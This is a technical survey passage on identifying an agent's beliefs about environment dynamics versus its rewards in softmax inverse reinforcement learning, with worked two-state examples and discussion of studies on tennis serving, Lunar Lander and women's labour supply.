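The pilot pushes down at this height to resist an updraft that doesn't exist, so the drone sinks and hovers around the mark. A pilot who knows the air is still and wants to hover at the mark would behave the same way. A larger imagined updraft, paired with a proportionally higher target, would explain the behavior equally well. The two costs therefore limit what the pilot can believe about the strength of the controls, but an observer learns nothing from the policy about the imagined updraft without already knowing where the pilot wants to be.

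## If the reward is known, can beliefs explain any policy?

Sometimes an observer knows what an agent wants but not how the agent thinks its actions work. For example, a tennis player who is serving wants to win the game, and someone playing Lunar Lander wants to land between the flags. If the observer holds the reward r fixed, there is often no P̂ that makes the observed policy optimal. In contrast, if the observer holds the beliefs fixed, there is always a reward that makes the policy optimal.

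### What beliefs can promise

Rearrange the reward formula so that the beliefs stand alone on the left:

γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) v(s′) = v(s) − r(s,a) + λ log π(a|s)

The sum is an average of v over the next states, and an average can't be lower than the smallest v or higher than the largest. So every state and action must satisfy

γ min v ≤ v(s) − r(s,a) + λ log π(a|s) ≤ γ max v.

If some v meets this condition, suitable beliefs exist. For example, the agent can believe that each action leads either to the state with the highest v or to the state with the lowest, with probabilities that give the required average of v.

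Let u(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) be the agent's immediate payoff from an action, including both the reward and the average taste shock when it picks that action. By the equation above, u(s,a) plus the discounted value the agent expects from the next state equals v(s) for every action. An action with a lower immediate payoff must therefore have a higher expected next-state value. But that expected value can't be higher than if the agent were certain to reach the best state, or lower than if it were certain to reach the worst.

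We can also remove v from the test. Let hi(s) and lo(s) be the largest and smallest immediate payoffs in state s. Suitable beliefs exist exactly when, for every s,

hi(s) − lo(s) ≤ (γ/(1 − γ)) × (max lo − min hi),

where the maximum and minimum on the right are over all states. To prove this, write M and m for the largest and smallest v. The condition on v says that

γm + hi(s) ≤ v(s) ≤ γM + lo(s),

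so hi(s) − lo(s) is at most γ(M − m). In the best state, v(s) = M, and the upper limit gives (1 − γ)M ≤ max lo. In the worst state, the lower limit gives (1 − γ)m ≥ min hi. Together these imply the test. Conversely, if the policy passes the test, set M = max lo/(1 − γ) and m = min hi/(1 − γ). Give the state with the largest lo(s) the value M, and every other state its lower limit. These values meet the condition.

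So for beliefs to explain every policy, unless all immediate payoffs are equal, the worst payoff in one state must be higher than the best payoff in another. Otherwise, no state is good enough for the agent to hope to reach, and making the agent more patient doesn't help.

### An agent with nothing to gain

Suppose the reward is the same number c for every state and action. The agent's policy then affects only the entropy bonus, which is at most λ log k per step. Choosing uniformly at random earns that maximum in every state, wherever the actions lead, and no other policy does. The agent therefore chooses uniformly, whatever it believes about the dynamics. If an observer knows that the reward is constant and sees an 80–20 split, no belief about the dynamics can explain it.

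If the reward is λ log π plus a constant, the agent follows π regardless of its beliefs, as shown earlier, so no beliefs can explain any other policy. A constant reward is the special case where π is uniform.

The same thing happens if the reward depends only on the action. An agent that gets 1 for every "stay" and 0 for every "go" chooses "stay" 73% of the time in both states when λ = 1. It can't choose "go" 80% of the time in B, because it has no reason to prefer one state to the other.

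Whatever beliefs we assume, we can therefore find a reward that makes the observed policy optimal, but once the reward is fixed, there may be no beliefs that make it optimal. We can set the reward to any number, whereas beliefs only change how likely the agent thinks it is to reach each state, and the reward limits how much better one state can be than another.

### The example with a known reward

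Suppose the observer knows that the two-state agent gets R for each step in A and nothing in B, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before. The immediate payoffs in A are R + 0.22 for "stay" and R + 1.61 for "go". In B they are 1.61 for "stay" and 0.22 for "go". If R is positive, the test requires 1.39 ≤ 9(R − 1.39), so R must be at least 1.54. If R is negative, it must be at most −1.54.

| Known reward in A, with 0 in B | Beliefs that fit the 80–20 splits |
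|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 1.54 | only the true dynamics |
| −1.54 | only the reversed dynamics |
| 2 | a two-dimensional set |

Knowing the reward answers the example's opening question. If the observer knows that the agent gets a reward of 1.54 in A, the agent must understand its actions. If it gets that reward in B instead, it must have them reversed. With a reward of 1, no belief could make the agent favour A that strongly. If it chose "stay" in A as often as "go" in B, it could choose each at most 71% of the time.

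With a reward of 2, the agent must think it has less control than it really has, but the observer can't tell how much less. The agent might believe that choosing "stay" over "go" in A raises its chance of being in A next by anything from 25 to 86 percentage points. The observer can still predict exactly how the agent would act if someone corrected its beliefs. Solving the equations with the known reward and the true dynamics gives an 86% chance of choosing "stay" in A, whatever the agent believed before.

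These conclusions depend on the temperature. When the reward was unknown, getting λ wrong only changed the reward's scale. With the scale fixed, λ determines how strongly the agent should favor better actions. The reward of 1 that fitted no beliefs at λ = 1 fits some beliefs at any λ up to 0.65. A state-only reward that isn't constant can fit any policy that gives every action a positive probability, provided λ is small enough, so an observer who knows what the agent wants but not how noisy it is can rule out very little. This is because, as λ approaches 0, the gap between hi(s) and lo(s) shrinks to 0 in each state, while the right side of the test approaches γ/(1 − γ) times the spread of the reward.

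### How much does one task reveal?

When some beliefs fit, there are usually many. Subtracting the policy's equations from the free numbers in the beliefs, both counted earlier, leaves

nk(n − 1) − n(k − 1)

dimensions. That is 2 of 4 in the two-state example, and 2,325 of 2,400 with 25 states and 4 actions. The subtraction is correct as long as v isn't constant and the agent gives every next state some chance, because each state-action pair then has its own equation and its own probabilities to adjust. At the edge of what is possible, as with a reward of exactly 1.54, fewer beliefs fit.

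So even complete knowledge of the reward removes only about 3% of the dimensions in the larger problem. An observer who can't narrow the beliefs further can look for actions that are consistent with every remaining belief. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) develops this approach for a more general class of world models.

Another option is to watch the agent do something else. Suppose it performs several tasks with different known rewards but the same beliefs. Each task supplies another n(k − 1) equations, so by counting, the observer needs at least

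k(n − 1)/(k − 1)

tasks to determine the beliefs. This comes to 2 in the two-state example and 32 in the larger one.

Counting can show that there are too few equations, but not that there are enough, since some may repeat what others already imply. With rewards that depend on the state and action, that is what happens. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, studies noiseless agents and finds exactly which transition probabilities lead to the same optimal actions for every such reward. Let p be the row of next-state probabilities for some action in state s, let eₛ be the row with a 1 for state s and zeros elsewhere, and let L be any invertible matrix whose rows sum to one. The new probabilities are

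q = [p + eₛ(L − I)/γ] L⁻¹,

with the same L for every state and action.

The same change is invisible in a softmax agent. If v is its soft value under the old beliefs, let w = Lv. Multiplying q by w gives

γqw = γpv + w(s) − v(s).

Every Q-value in state s therefore changes by w(s) − v(s). The soft value changes by the same amount, so the policy stays the same. The choice of L doesn't depend on the reward, so this holds for every task at once.

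L has n(n − 1) free numbers. If the agent gives every next state some chance, any L close enough to the identity matrix produces genuine probabilities, so this many dimensions stay open however many tasks the observer sees:

| | Two-state example | 25 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of beliefs | 4 | 2,400 |
| Left after one task | 2 | 2,325 |
| Tasks needed, by counting | 2 | 32 |
| Left after any number of tasks with rewards r(s,a) | 2 | 600 |

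A second task typically adds nothing in the two-state example, while in the larger one, 24 sufficiently different tasks reveal as much as any number of such tasks can. If the observer guesses the soft value of every state in each of the 24 tasks, each action has 24 equations. Together with the requirement that probabilities sum to one, these determine the action's 25 next-state probabilities. The guesses contain 600 free numbers, as many as L, and changing them is equivalent to changing L. A 25th task can't help, because L doesn't affect behaviour there either.

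Consider two agents in the two-state world with γ = 0.9. One thinks that each action works 90% of the time. The other thinks that "stay" always works but "go" works only two times in seven. These agents follow the same policy under every reward r(s,a). The second agent thinks it has much less control over its next state, but this is exactly offset because it also expects to stay in each state longer, which makes being in the better state matter more to it.

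The observer can tell the two agents apart by offering a reward that depends on what an action leads to. Suppose the only reward is 1 for choosing "go" in A and arriving in B. The first agent thinks it has a 90% chance of getting the reward, and the second thinks it has a 29% chance. With λ = 1, the first chooses "go" in A 64% of the time and the second 55%. Batra proves that, for noiseless agents, knowing the best actions for every reward of this kind determines the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions.

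### Learning what players believe

Reddy and colleagues used several tasks for this reason. They warn that with only one task, an algorithm might infer that the user expects every action to lead straight to the target. A softmax user who believed exactly that would choose at random, so the inferred beliefs must make the actions the user takes most often look better than the rest. Very strange beliefs can still meet that condition. In the simulations, the learned beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew.

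In Lunar Lander, the tasks were nine possible landing sites. Rewarding the agent for arriving somewhere is equivalent to a state-only reward, so L can still hide false beliefs if the tasks differ only in where the agent should go, even when there are several of them. The possibilities narrowed because the model of the game had only a few parameters, such as engine power and game speed.

The result could only be checked indirectly, because nobody knows what the players really believed. With assistance, the players landed more often, and their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between controls more, making 84 actions per minute instead of 18. But a model can be useful without describing what the players believed. The model's slow game speed could reflect the players' slow reactions rather than their beliefs.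 Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people might know the true dynamics and still plan with a simpler version because the true one is too hard to compute.

### Do tennis players misjudge their serves?

In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to experts with a lot at stake. They analysed where top professionals aim their serves (to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body). They assumed that the server gets 1 for winning the service game and 0 for losing it, and sought to infer the server's beliefs about how likely a serve in each direction is to land in and, if it does, how likely the server is to win the rally.

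Anderson and colleagues' main analysis covers 10 pairings of star players, such as Nadal serving to Djokovic, with between 1,050 and 2,372 serves each. The state includes the score and the directions of the last two first serves, which gives 298 possible states. Estimating each probability separately would take 1,788 parameters. They described the probabilities with 32 parameters and added one for the temperature. Rawat and Rust credit both the known reward and these restrictions with making the beliefs identifiable.

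The servers could have chosen better directions for their serves. Anderson and colleagues calculated from the actual outcomes that Nadal could raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% by changing only his serve directions, assuming Djokovic didn't adapt. They attribute such gaps mainly to false beliefs about the two players' strengths and weaknesses rather than to poor planning.

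But when they assumed that servers plan ahead to win the whole game, the beliefs needed to explain the choices were implausibly pessimistic. Nadal would have had to expect to win 64% of his service games against Federer, when he won 79% of those in the sample, and Murray would have had to expect 58% against Djokovic, when he won 72%. A statistical test rejected this model for nine of the ten pairings. A model in which the server tries only to win the current point, or only the current serve, usually fitted better and required less distorted beliefs.

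This makes the reward seem less settled than it did at first. The inferred beliefs depend on whether the model rewards winning the game, the point or the serve, even though everyone agrees that the player wants to win. The estimated temperatures were also close to zero. An agent with so little noise mixes its serves only if it thinks the options are almost equally good, so the model could fit the mixed serves only by inferring beliefs that made the options almost equal.

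Anderson and colleagues fitted one set of probabilities to both where the players served and what happened next, so the resulting "beliefs" are a compromise between what would explain the choices and what was true. If a player was badly mistaken, the outcomes would have pulled the estimate toward the facts. A reviewer suggested that players may also know things about their own health or stamina that the data don't show. Anderson and colleagues accept this limitation but argue that better strategies still existed on average.

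### Agents that can pursue many goals

An observer studying a person can only use the tasks that person happens to perform, but an AI system that accepts instructions can be given any number of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at enough goals, an observer can infer the transition probabilities of its environment from its policy.

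The environment is assumed to have finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's policy is assumed to be deterministic, and for every goal up to depth N, its chance of success is at least (1 − f) times the best possible, where f is the failure rate.

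The method works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose the observer wants to know how often action a in state s leads to s′. The agent must return to s and take a repeatedly, and it can succeed in either of two ways: by arriving in s′ at most r times, or by arriving there more than r times. Its actions show which one it is aiming for. If r is low, a good agent bets on "more than r", and if r is high, it bets on "at most r". The point where it switches is close to the typical number of arrivals, which gives the probability. For a true probability P, the error is at most

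√( 2P(1 − P) / ((N − 1)(1 − f)) ).

For example, if P is one half and the agent achieves at least half the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.1. For rare transitions, the error can be large relative to P.

These goals avoid the ambiguity that Batra found because they depend on which state follows a particular action. They must also extend beyond the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy puts no useful limit on any transition probability.

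The experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) addresses uneven competence more directly, with a guarantee for each transition that depends only on goals involving that transition.

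*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part. It also notes that if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, in which case nobody can recover them from the policy.

The theorem recovers the true dynamics, P, not the agent's beliefs. The agent succeeds in the real world, so its choices must reflect how that world works. Richens and colleagues say they are not trying to find the agent's subjective model. The theorem generally doesn't cover an agent with mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. In the two-state example, if the goal is to get from A to B and the agent believes the effects of its actions are reversed, it will choose "stay" forever and never arrive.

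They also describe a version that does recover beliefs. It replaces the assumption that the agent does well in reality with the assumption that its policy is nearly optimal according to its own model of the world. The same algorithm and error bound then apply to P̂. For the agent with reversed actions, the algorithm would return the reversed dynamics. But the observer has to assume from the start that the agent uses a single model for every goal, whereas in the original version, the observer can check the agent's competence by counting how often it succeeds.

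## Can behaviour over time or across environments separate beliefs from rewards?

In an unchanging world, a softmax agent has a single policy, so watching it for longer only gives more precise estimates of the same n(k − 1) numbers. The observer can get new numbers by watching the agent when its time is running out, as when a worker approaches retirement, or when it moves to a different environment. The extra policies help only if the observer knows that something else about the agent has stayed the same.

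### When time runs out

Suppose the agent acts for T periods and nothing after that matters to it. Its policy πₜ and soft value vₜ can now differ from one period t to the next. If its reward can differ too, the old construction still works. For any beliefs and any values vₜ, with the value after the last period set to zero, the reward

rₜ(s,a) = λ log πₜ(a|s) + vₜ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) vₜ₊₁(s′)

makes the whole sequence of policies optimal. Cao and colleagues give this formula for known dynamics, and as before the proof works for any beliefs.

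If the reward and the beliefs both stay constant, each further period adds n(k − 1) equations and no unknowns. The reward and beliefs together have n²k free numbers, so enough periods might determine nearly all of them. The observer cannot detect two kinds of change in any period: adding a constant to the reward, and adding the same amount c(s′) to the agent's believed probability of next state s′ in every state and for every action. With the reward unchanged, the second shifts every Q in a period by the same amount, so no policy changes. These two changes account for n of the n²k dimensions. By counting, the observer therefore needs at least (nk − 1)/(k − 1) periods, which is 3 in the two-state example and 33 with 25 states and 4 actions.

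The two-state example shows why counting isn't enough. Give each of the earlier agents a final period, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before. All of them choose "stay" in A 80% of the time in every period except the last:

| Reward | Beliefs | "Stay" in A in the last period |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54 in A, 0 in B | true | 50% |
| 0 in A, 1.54 in B | reversed | 50% |
| From v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | true | 62% |
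| From v(A) = 1, v(B) = 0 | reversed | 91% |
| λ log π | any | 80% |

In the last period, the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal its immediate rewards. This distinguishes agents that like an action for its own sake from those that choose it for where it leads. But the two original stories still match in every period. In both, A and B differ in value by 1.54 throughout, so the agent's behaviour doesn't change until the end, and the observer gets only one new piece of information.

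### Recovering beliefs from changes in behaviour

An and colleagues prove that an observer can recover both beliefs and rewards if behaviour changes enough as the end approaches. Their main result for a finite horizon assumes that:

- the observer knows the distribution of the taste shocks and the discount factor
- the agent's reward and beliefs don't change over time
- one reference action has zero reward in every state
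- the observer knows what the agent believes about the reference action in one state

The last assumption removes the drift. The third assumption, the anchor from an earlier section, is needed when the record stops before the agent's last period. Without it, the observer could add the same function h(s) to the soft value in every period and reshape the reward to match.

With two states, the method takes only a few lines. Let "go" be the reference action, let δₜ = vₜ(A) − vₜ(B), and let qₜ be λ times the log odds of "stay" against "go" in A. As before, d(A) is how much more likely the agent thinks it is to be in A next if it chooses "stay" in A instead of "go". Then

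qₜ = r(A,stay) − r(A,go) + γ d(A) δₜ₊₁.

Now subtract the same equation for the previous period. The rewards cancel because they are constant. Writing Δ for the change from one period to the next,

Δqₜ = γ d(A) Δδₜ₊₁.

The changes in δ are still unknown, but the reference action supplies a second equation. The soft value of a state is the Q of "go" minus λ log πₜ(go|s). Let zₜ be λ log(πₜ(go|A)/πₜ(go|B)), and let e be how much more likely the agent thinks "go" is to lead to A from A than from B. Subtracting the value of B from that of A, and then subtracting the previous period, gives

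Δδₜ = −Δzₜ + γe Δδₜ₊₁.

Using the first result to replace both changes in δ leaves

γe Δqₜ − γ d(A) Δzₜ = Δqₜ₋₁.

The observer can calculate every q and z from the policies, so only d(A) and e are unknown. Each equation uses three consecutive periods, so four consecutive periods give the two equations needed to solve for them. The corresponding changes in B then give the agent's beliefs about "stay" there.

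With n states, the numbers d(A) and e become matrices, and An and colleagues need 2n consecutive periods, or 50 for 25 states. If the observer knows the agent's beliefs about the reference action in every state, n + 1 periods are enough. Two rank conditions must also hold. First, the agent must think that some action's effects differ enough from those of the reference action, which here means that d(A) isn't zero. Second, the changes in behaviour must be varied enough for the equations to have a single solution. A policy that stays constant until the final period, as in the table above, fails the second condition.

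For an example that passes, suppose the agent gets 1 for choosing "stay" in A and nothing otherwise, and knows how its actions work. Its last four periods look like this:

| | Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A | 84.3% | 84.1% | 82.6% | 73.1% |
| "Go" in B | 66.4% | 66.0% | 63.6% | 50.0% |

With the exact probabilities, the two equations give d(A) = 1 and e = −1, which are the true dynamics. These differences are possible only if the underlying probabilities are zero or one, which leaves no room for a drift. But if the observer first rounds each probability to the nearest percent, the equations give d(A) = −2.3 and e = 2.9. Neither is a possible difference between probabilities, and d(A) has the sign that corresponds to reversed actions. Small errors change the solution this much because behaviour in the earlier periods has almost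 settled down, which makes the two equations nearly multiples of each other.

### Simulated agents and working women

An and colleagues recommend maximum likelihood over the closed form, which requires inverting matrices that can be nearly singular. The 2018 working-paper version tests the method on simulated agents with three states, two actions and six periods. When the agents had false beliefs, a model that assumed their beliefs were correct got the rewards wrong, and its estimates didn't improve with more data. The true rewards were −2, 0.4 and 2.1. With 2,500 agents, that model estimated them as −2.53, 0.24 and 2.56, while a model that also estimated the beliefs gave −2.00, 0.40 and 2.13.

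The beliefs were much harder to estimate. Even with 2,500 agents, the standard error for one believed probability was 0.39, which is larger than the standard deviation of a number drawn uniformly at random between zero and one (0.29).

They then applied the method to women aged 39 to 60 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families. In the model, a household decides each year whether the wife works, and it has beliefs about how this will affect its income the following year, which can be low (up to $17,000), medium or high (above $150,000). They treat 60 as the last age at which the household makes this decision, and assume that high-income households with a working wife have correct beliefs.

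The estimated beliefs are far from the truth. If the wife doesn't work, high-income households supposedly expect a 45% chance of falling into the low-income group within a year, when the actual figure is 0.7%. Low-income households expect a 25% chance of moving to a high income, compared with an actual 0.2%. Correcting these beliefs would change behaviour only slightly. At age 55, the probability of working would rise from 45.9% to 47.5% for women in low-income households and fall from 65.0% to 61.2% for those in high-income ones.

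An and colleagues conclude that workers don't have rational expectations about income. That may well be true, but the particular beliefs they estimate are hard to credit, and the estimates might be wrong because the predicted probability of working changes so little at most ages. Between 55 and 58, it changes by about 0.1 percentage points for the low-income group, less than 0.01 for the medium-income group and 0.3 for the high-income group. The changes reach one to four points only in the last two years. The model has 13 unknown rewards and beliefs, and the policy supplies three numbers at any one age, so the rest of the information must come from these changes. Yet the sample has only about a thousand women at each age, so the overall share who work has a sampling error of around 1.5 points.

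The changes could also have other causes. A woman might work less as she approaches 60 because her health gets worse or because her husband has retired. The model holds the reward for working fixed at a given income, so within it only the approaching end and the household's beliefs about income can account for such a change. It also assumes that the household learns nothing from 20 years of experience about how its income behaves.

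### Behaviour that never changes

If the horizon is infinite, the policy is constant, so it has no changes over time to use. An and colleagues instead use a second state variable, w, such as an economic indicator that the agent understands well. The observer must know how w evolves and assume that the agent knows it too. The agent must also expect w and the original state, x, to evolve independently, given the current state and action.

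The observer starts with a reference action that has zero reward and whose effects the agent is known to understand. As an earlier section showed, this determines all the soft values. The rewards of the other actions are unknown, but the method assumes they change linearly with w. The observer takes the log odds at three neighbouring values of w and subtracts the first change from the second. A linear reward changes by the same amount both times, so it cancels. The remainder depends only on the agent's beliefs about x and on known values, and the observer can solve for the beliefs if w has at least two more values than x and a rank condition holds.

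The method depends on the reward being linear in w. If the reward could depend on w in any way, the anchor would again select one reward for every belief, and all beliefs would fit the behaviour. Using the method therefore requires a reason to think that, for example, the appeal of working rises by the same amount with each step in the economic indicator.

*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* used similar variation to find out how patient agents are. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) studies behaviour over several periods to identify two discount parameters, one of which allows for extra impatience about the present. It assumes rational expectations, so the recorded transitions reveal the agent's beliefs. Changes in behaviour over time could reflect either unusual discounting or false beliefs, so the observer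 has to assume something about one to learn about the other. However, An and colleagues show that a single record can reveal both beliefs and an ordinary discount factor, but only if the observer already knows the agent's beliefs about one action in every state.

### A finite horizon with known dynamics

The finite horizon is much more informative when the dynamics are known. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) distinguish two levels of identifiability. A model is weakly identifiable if the observer can tell how much more total reward one path gives than another from the same starting point. It is strongly identifiable if the observer can recover the reward for each state and action up to a constant. They prove that a softmax agent with deterministic dynamics and a fixed starting state is always weakly identifiable, because it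 can follow any path and takes better paths more often. Strong identifiability also requires enough variety in the paths. They study this using a graph of state-action pairs, which they call coverable if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be at any pair.

Cao and colleagues extend this to random transitions and any known final reward. They prove in Theorem 3 that the observer can't identify a constant reward unless there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. Theorem 4 adds a sufficient condition. Each sequence of actions gives a list of the discounted time the agent expects to spend in each state. If n of these lists are linearly independent, the policies determine the reward up to a constant, provided that some constant reward fits them.

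The two-state example meets these conditions with only two periods. Suppose the observer sees 80–20 splits followed by 50–50 splits. If the agent knows how the actions work, its reward must be 1.54 higher in A than in B. If it believes their effects are reversed, its reward must be 1.54 higher in B than in A. The behaviour therefore determines the reward difference only if the agent's beliefs are known.

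### The same agent in several environments

The observer could instead see how the agent behaves when the dynamics change. Cao and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that policies from two value-distinguishing environments, as described earlier, determine a shared reward up to a constant. A change in the discount factor can also be enough.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study noiseless agents with state-only rewards and let the observer choose the environments. No experiment can remove what they call representational ambiguity, such as the scale of the reward. Experimental ambiguity arises because one environment doesn't test all of the agent's preferences. If the observer can create any dynamics, a logarithmic number of experiments is enough to remove experimental ambiguity. If theObserver must choose from a fixed list, picking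 the most informative environment at each step comes close to the best possible result.

Rolland and colleagues turn the value-distinguishing condition into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place I − γP₁ₐ beside I − γP₂ₐ, where P₁ₐ and P₂ₐ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments, and they stack these blocks for all actions. The reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. All 100 random problems they tried, each with 18 states and 5 actions, met this condition.

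If part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what the agent does, no number of environments is enough to identify the reward. The observer may still be able to predict behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues found that, in a windy grid with 400 states, watching experts under four wind patterns was enough to predict the best policy under other patterns, even though the reward remained ambiguous.

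*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on Amin and Singh's work with a measure of how much each environment reveals about each part of the reward. Some parts do not affect behaviour in a given environment, so no amount of data from that environment can reveal them, but another environment might. The parts the observer can identify accumulate across environments.

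Researchers often have only one environment to study. Rawat and Rust mention car buyers in Denmark, where taxes on new cars have long been among the highest in the world and have changed little. Economists therefore had to predict the effect of a tax cut from behaviour under high taxes.

All the theorems above also assume that the agent knows each environment's dynamics. The psychologist can move the walls of the maze, but can't be sure that the mouse has learned the new layout. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert while its environment changes, provided that the expert adapts. If the expert adapts slowly, the observer records a policy suited to the old environment and attributes it to the new one.

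In the two-state world, suppose the second environment swaps the effects of the two actions. An agent that wants A and understands both environments will switch from "stay" to "go" in A. An agent that wants B but mistakes each action for the other in both environments will do the same. An observer who assumes that agents' beliefs are true will conclude that both agents prefer A. A third agent also wants A but never notices the swap, so its policy stays the same. The observer will infer the reward λ log π for this agent and conclude that it simply likes choosing "stay" in A and "go" in B.

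### How small a difference in belief is enough?

If the agent's beliefs can be anything in each environment, more environments don't help. With 25 states and 4 actions, each new environment adds 75 equations but 2,400 unknown beliefs. We can even give the agent the same soft value v in two environments. Writing the reward formula for each and setting the two rewards equal shows that a common reward fits both policies if

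Σₛ′ [P̂₂(s′|s,a) − P̂₁(s′|s,a)] v(s′) = (λ/γ) log(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s))

for every state and action. To satisfy this, the observer can suppose that the agent shifts a little probability between the best and worst states. The amount needed is the right side divided by the spread of v. Since v can have any spread, an arbitrarily small difference in beliefs can explain an arbitrarily large difference in behaviour.

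For example, set v(A) = 100 and v(B) = 0 in the two-state world. Suppose that in the first environment the agent knows exactly how its actions work and follows the usual 80–20 policy. In the second, it thinks that each action has the other's effect 1.5% of the time. If the reward is the same in both environments, the agent's policy reverses in the second, where it chooses "stay" in A and "go" in B only 20% of the time instead of 80%.

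The reward that does this is strange. In A, it gives 9.8 for "stay" and 98.4 for "go", while in B it gives −1.6 for "stay" and −90.2 for "go". The agent's two options in A are worth 99.8 and 98.4, so the large gains and losses it chooses between almost cancel out. An observer can rule out this reward by limiting the size of rewards, but the limit has to be stricter for a patient agent, because its values can be much more spread out than its rewards.

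The observer could instead limit how wrong the agent is about each environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that a small enough error in the estimated transition probabilities can't invalidate their rank test. Their proof compares two sets of transition tables, so it works just as well if one set contains the agent's beliefs. Let σ be the second smallest singular value of their matrix for the true dynamics. This measures how far the matrix is from failing the test. If the agent's table for each action is within ε of the true one, in the spectral norm, and

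σ > εγ√(2k),

then the reward is still determined up to a constant for each permitted pair of beliefs, and the inferred values can't grow without limit. In the two-state world with the swapped second environment, σ is 0.2. The guarantee therefore covers an agent that misplaces up to 5 percentage points of probability for each action. The agent in the last example is within this limit in the second environment if that environment is nearly the same as the first, but not if it swaps the actions. So the observer should choose environments that differ by much more than the agent's likely mistakes.

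### Estimating rewards and beliefs together

Several methods estimate an agent's rewards and beliefs from a single record of its behaviour without establishing that the record determines both. The likelihood of the record has one part for the agent's choices, which depend on its reward and beliefs, and another for the resulting transitions, which depend only on the true dynamics. If the beliefs need not match the true dynamics, the transitions contain no information about them, so something else has to constrain them.

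*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* tested its joint method on a simulated agent whose beliefs matched the true dynamics. The agent crossed a landscape taken from a satellite image, where its moves succeeded 80% of the time on open ground and 30% in forest. The reward had only two features, the brightness of the image and whether the agent had reached its goal. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices provide evidence about the dynamics, since a detour around a forest suggests that forests are hard to cross. The joint method estimated the transition probabilities more accurately than a count of recorded transitions did, and its results transferred better to a second landscape. But if the agent wrongly believed that forests were hard to cross, the same detour would make the estimated dynamics less accurate.

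Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tie the beliefs down less tightly. They maximise the average of

log π(a|s) + w log P̂(s′|s,a)

over the recorded choices and transitions. The first term rewards explanations that predict the agent's choices. The second is a prior that favours beliefs under which the recorded transitions were likely, and the weight w expresses how well informed the observer thinks the agent is. Wei and colleagues warn that, without such a prior, a method can't tell a truly high reward from false optimism about where an action leads. They say that their prior eases this problem "to some extent".

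If the reward is unrestricted, though, the first term doesn't distinguish between beliefs, so the prior alone determines which beliefs the method selects. The second term is largest when the beliefs match the recorded transitions, so for any positive w the method will treat the agent's beliefs as true wherever there are data. In the two-state example, it would never select reversed beliefs, because they make every recorded transition impossible.

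This matters less for Wei and colleagues' goal, a policy that works well when data are limited. With a large w, the estimated dynamics stay accurate where the expert went and become pessimistic elsewhere, so the learned policy is less likely to enter unfamiliar situations. On simulated robots, their algorithms outperformed the best existing methods that learn from a fixed dataset.

Beliefs about other people raise the same problem. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes models in which a firm's future depends on its competitors' investments as well as its own. Economists usually assume that each firm correctly predicts the others' strategies, which serves the same purpose as assuming rational expectations. An and colleagues cite work by Aguirregabiria and Magesan that drops this assumption and estimates firms' payoffs together with their possibly mistaken beliefs about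 rivals. In some of these games, a rival's decision affects profits immediately, so even in its last period a firm must guess what its rivals will do. Its final choice therefore doesn't reveal its payoffs separately from its beliefs.
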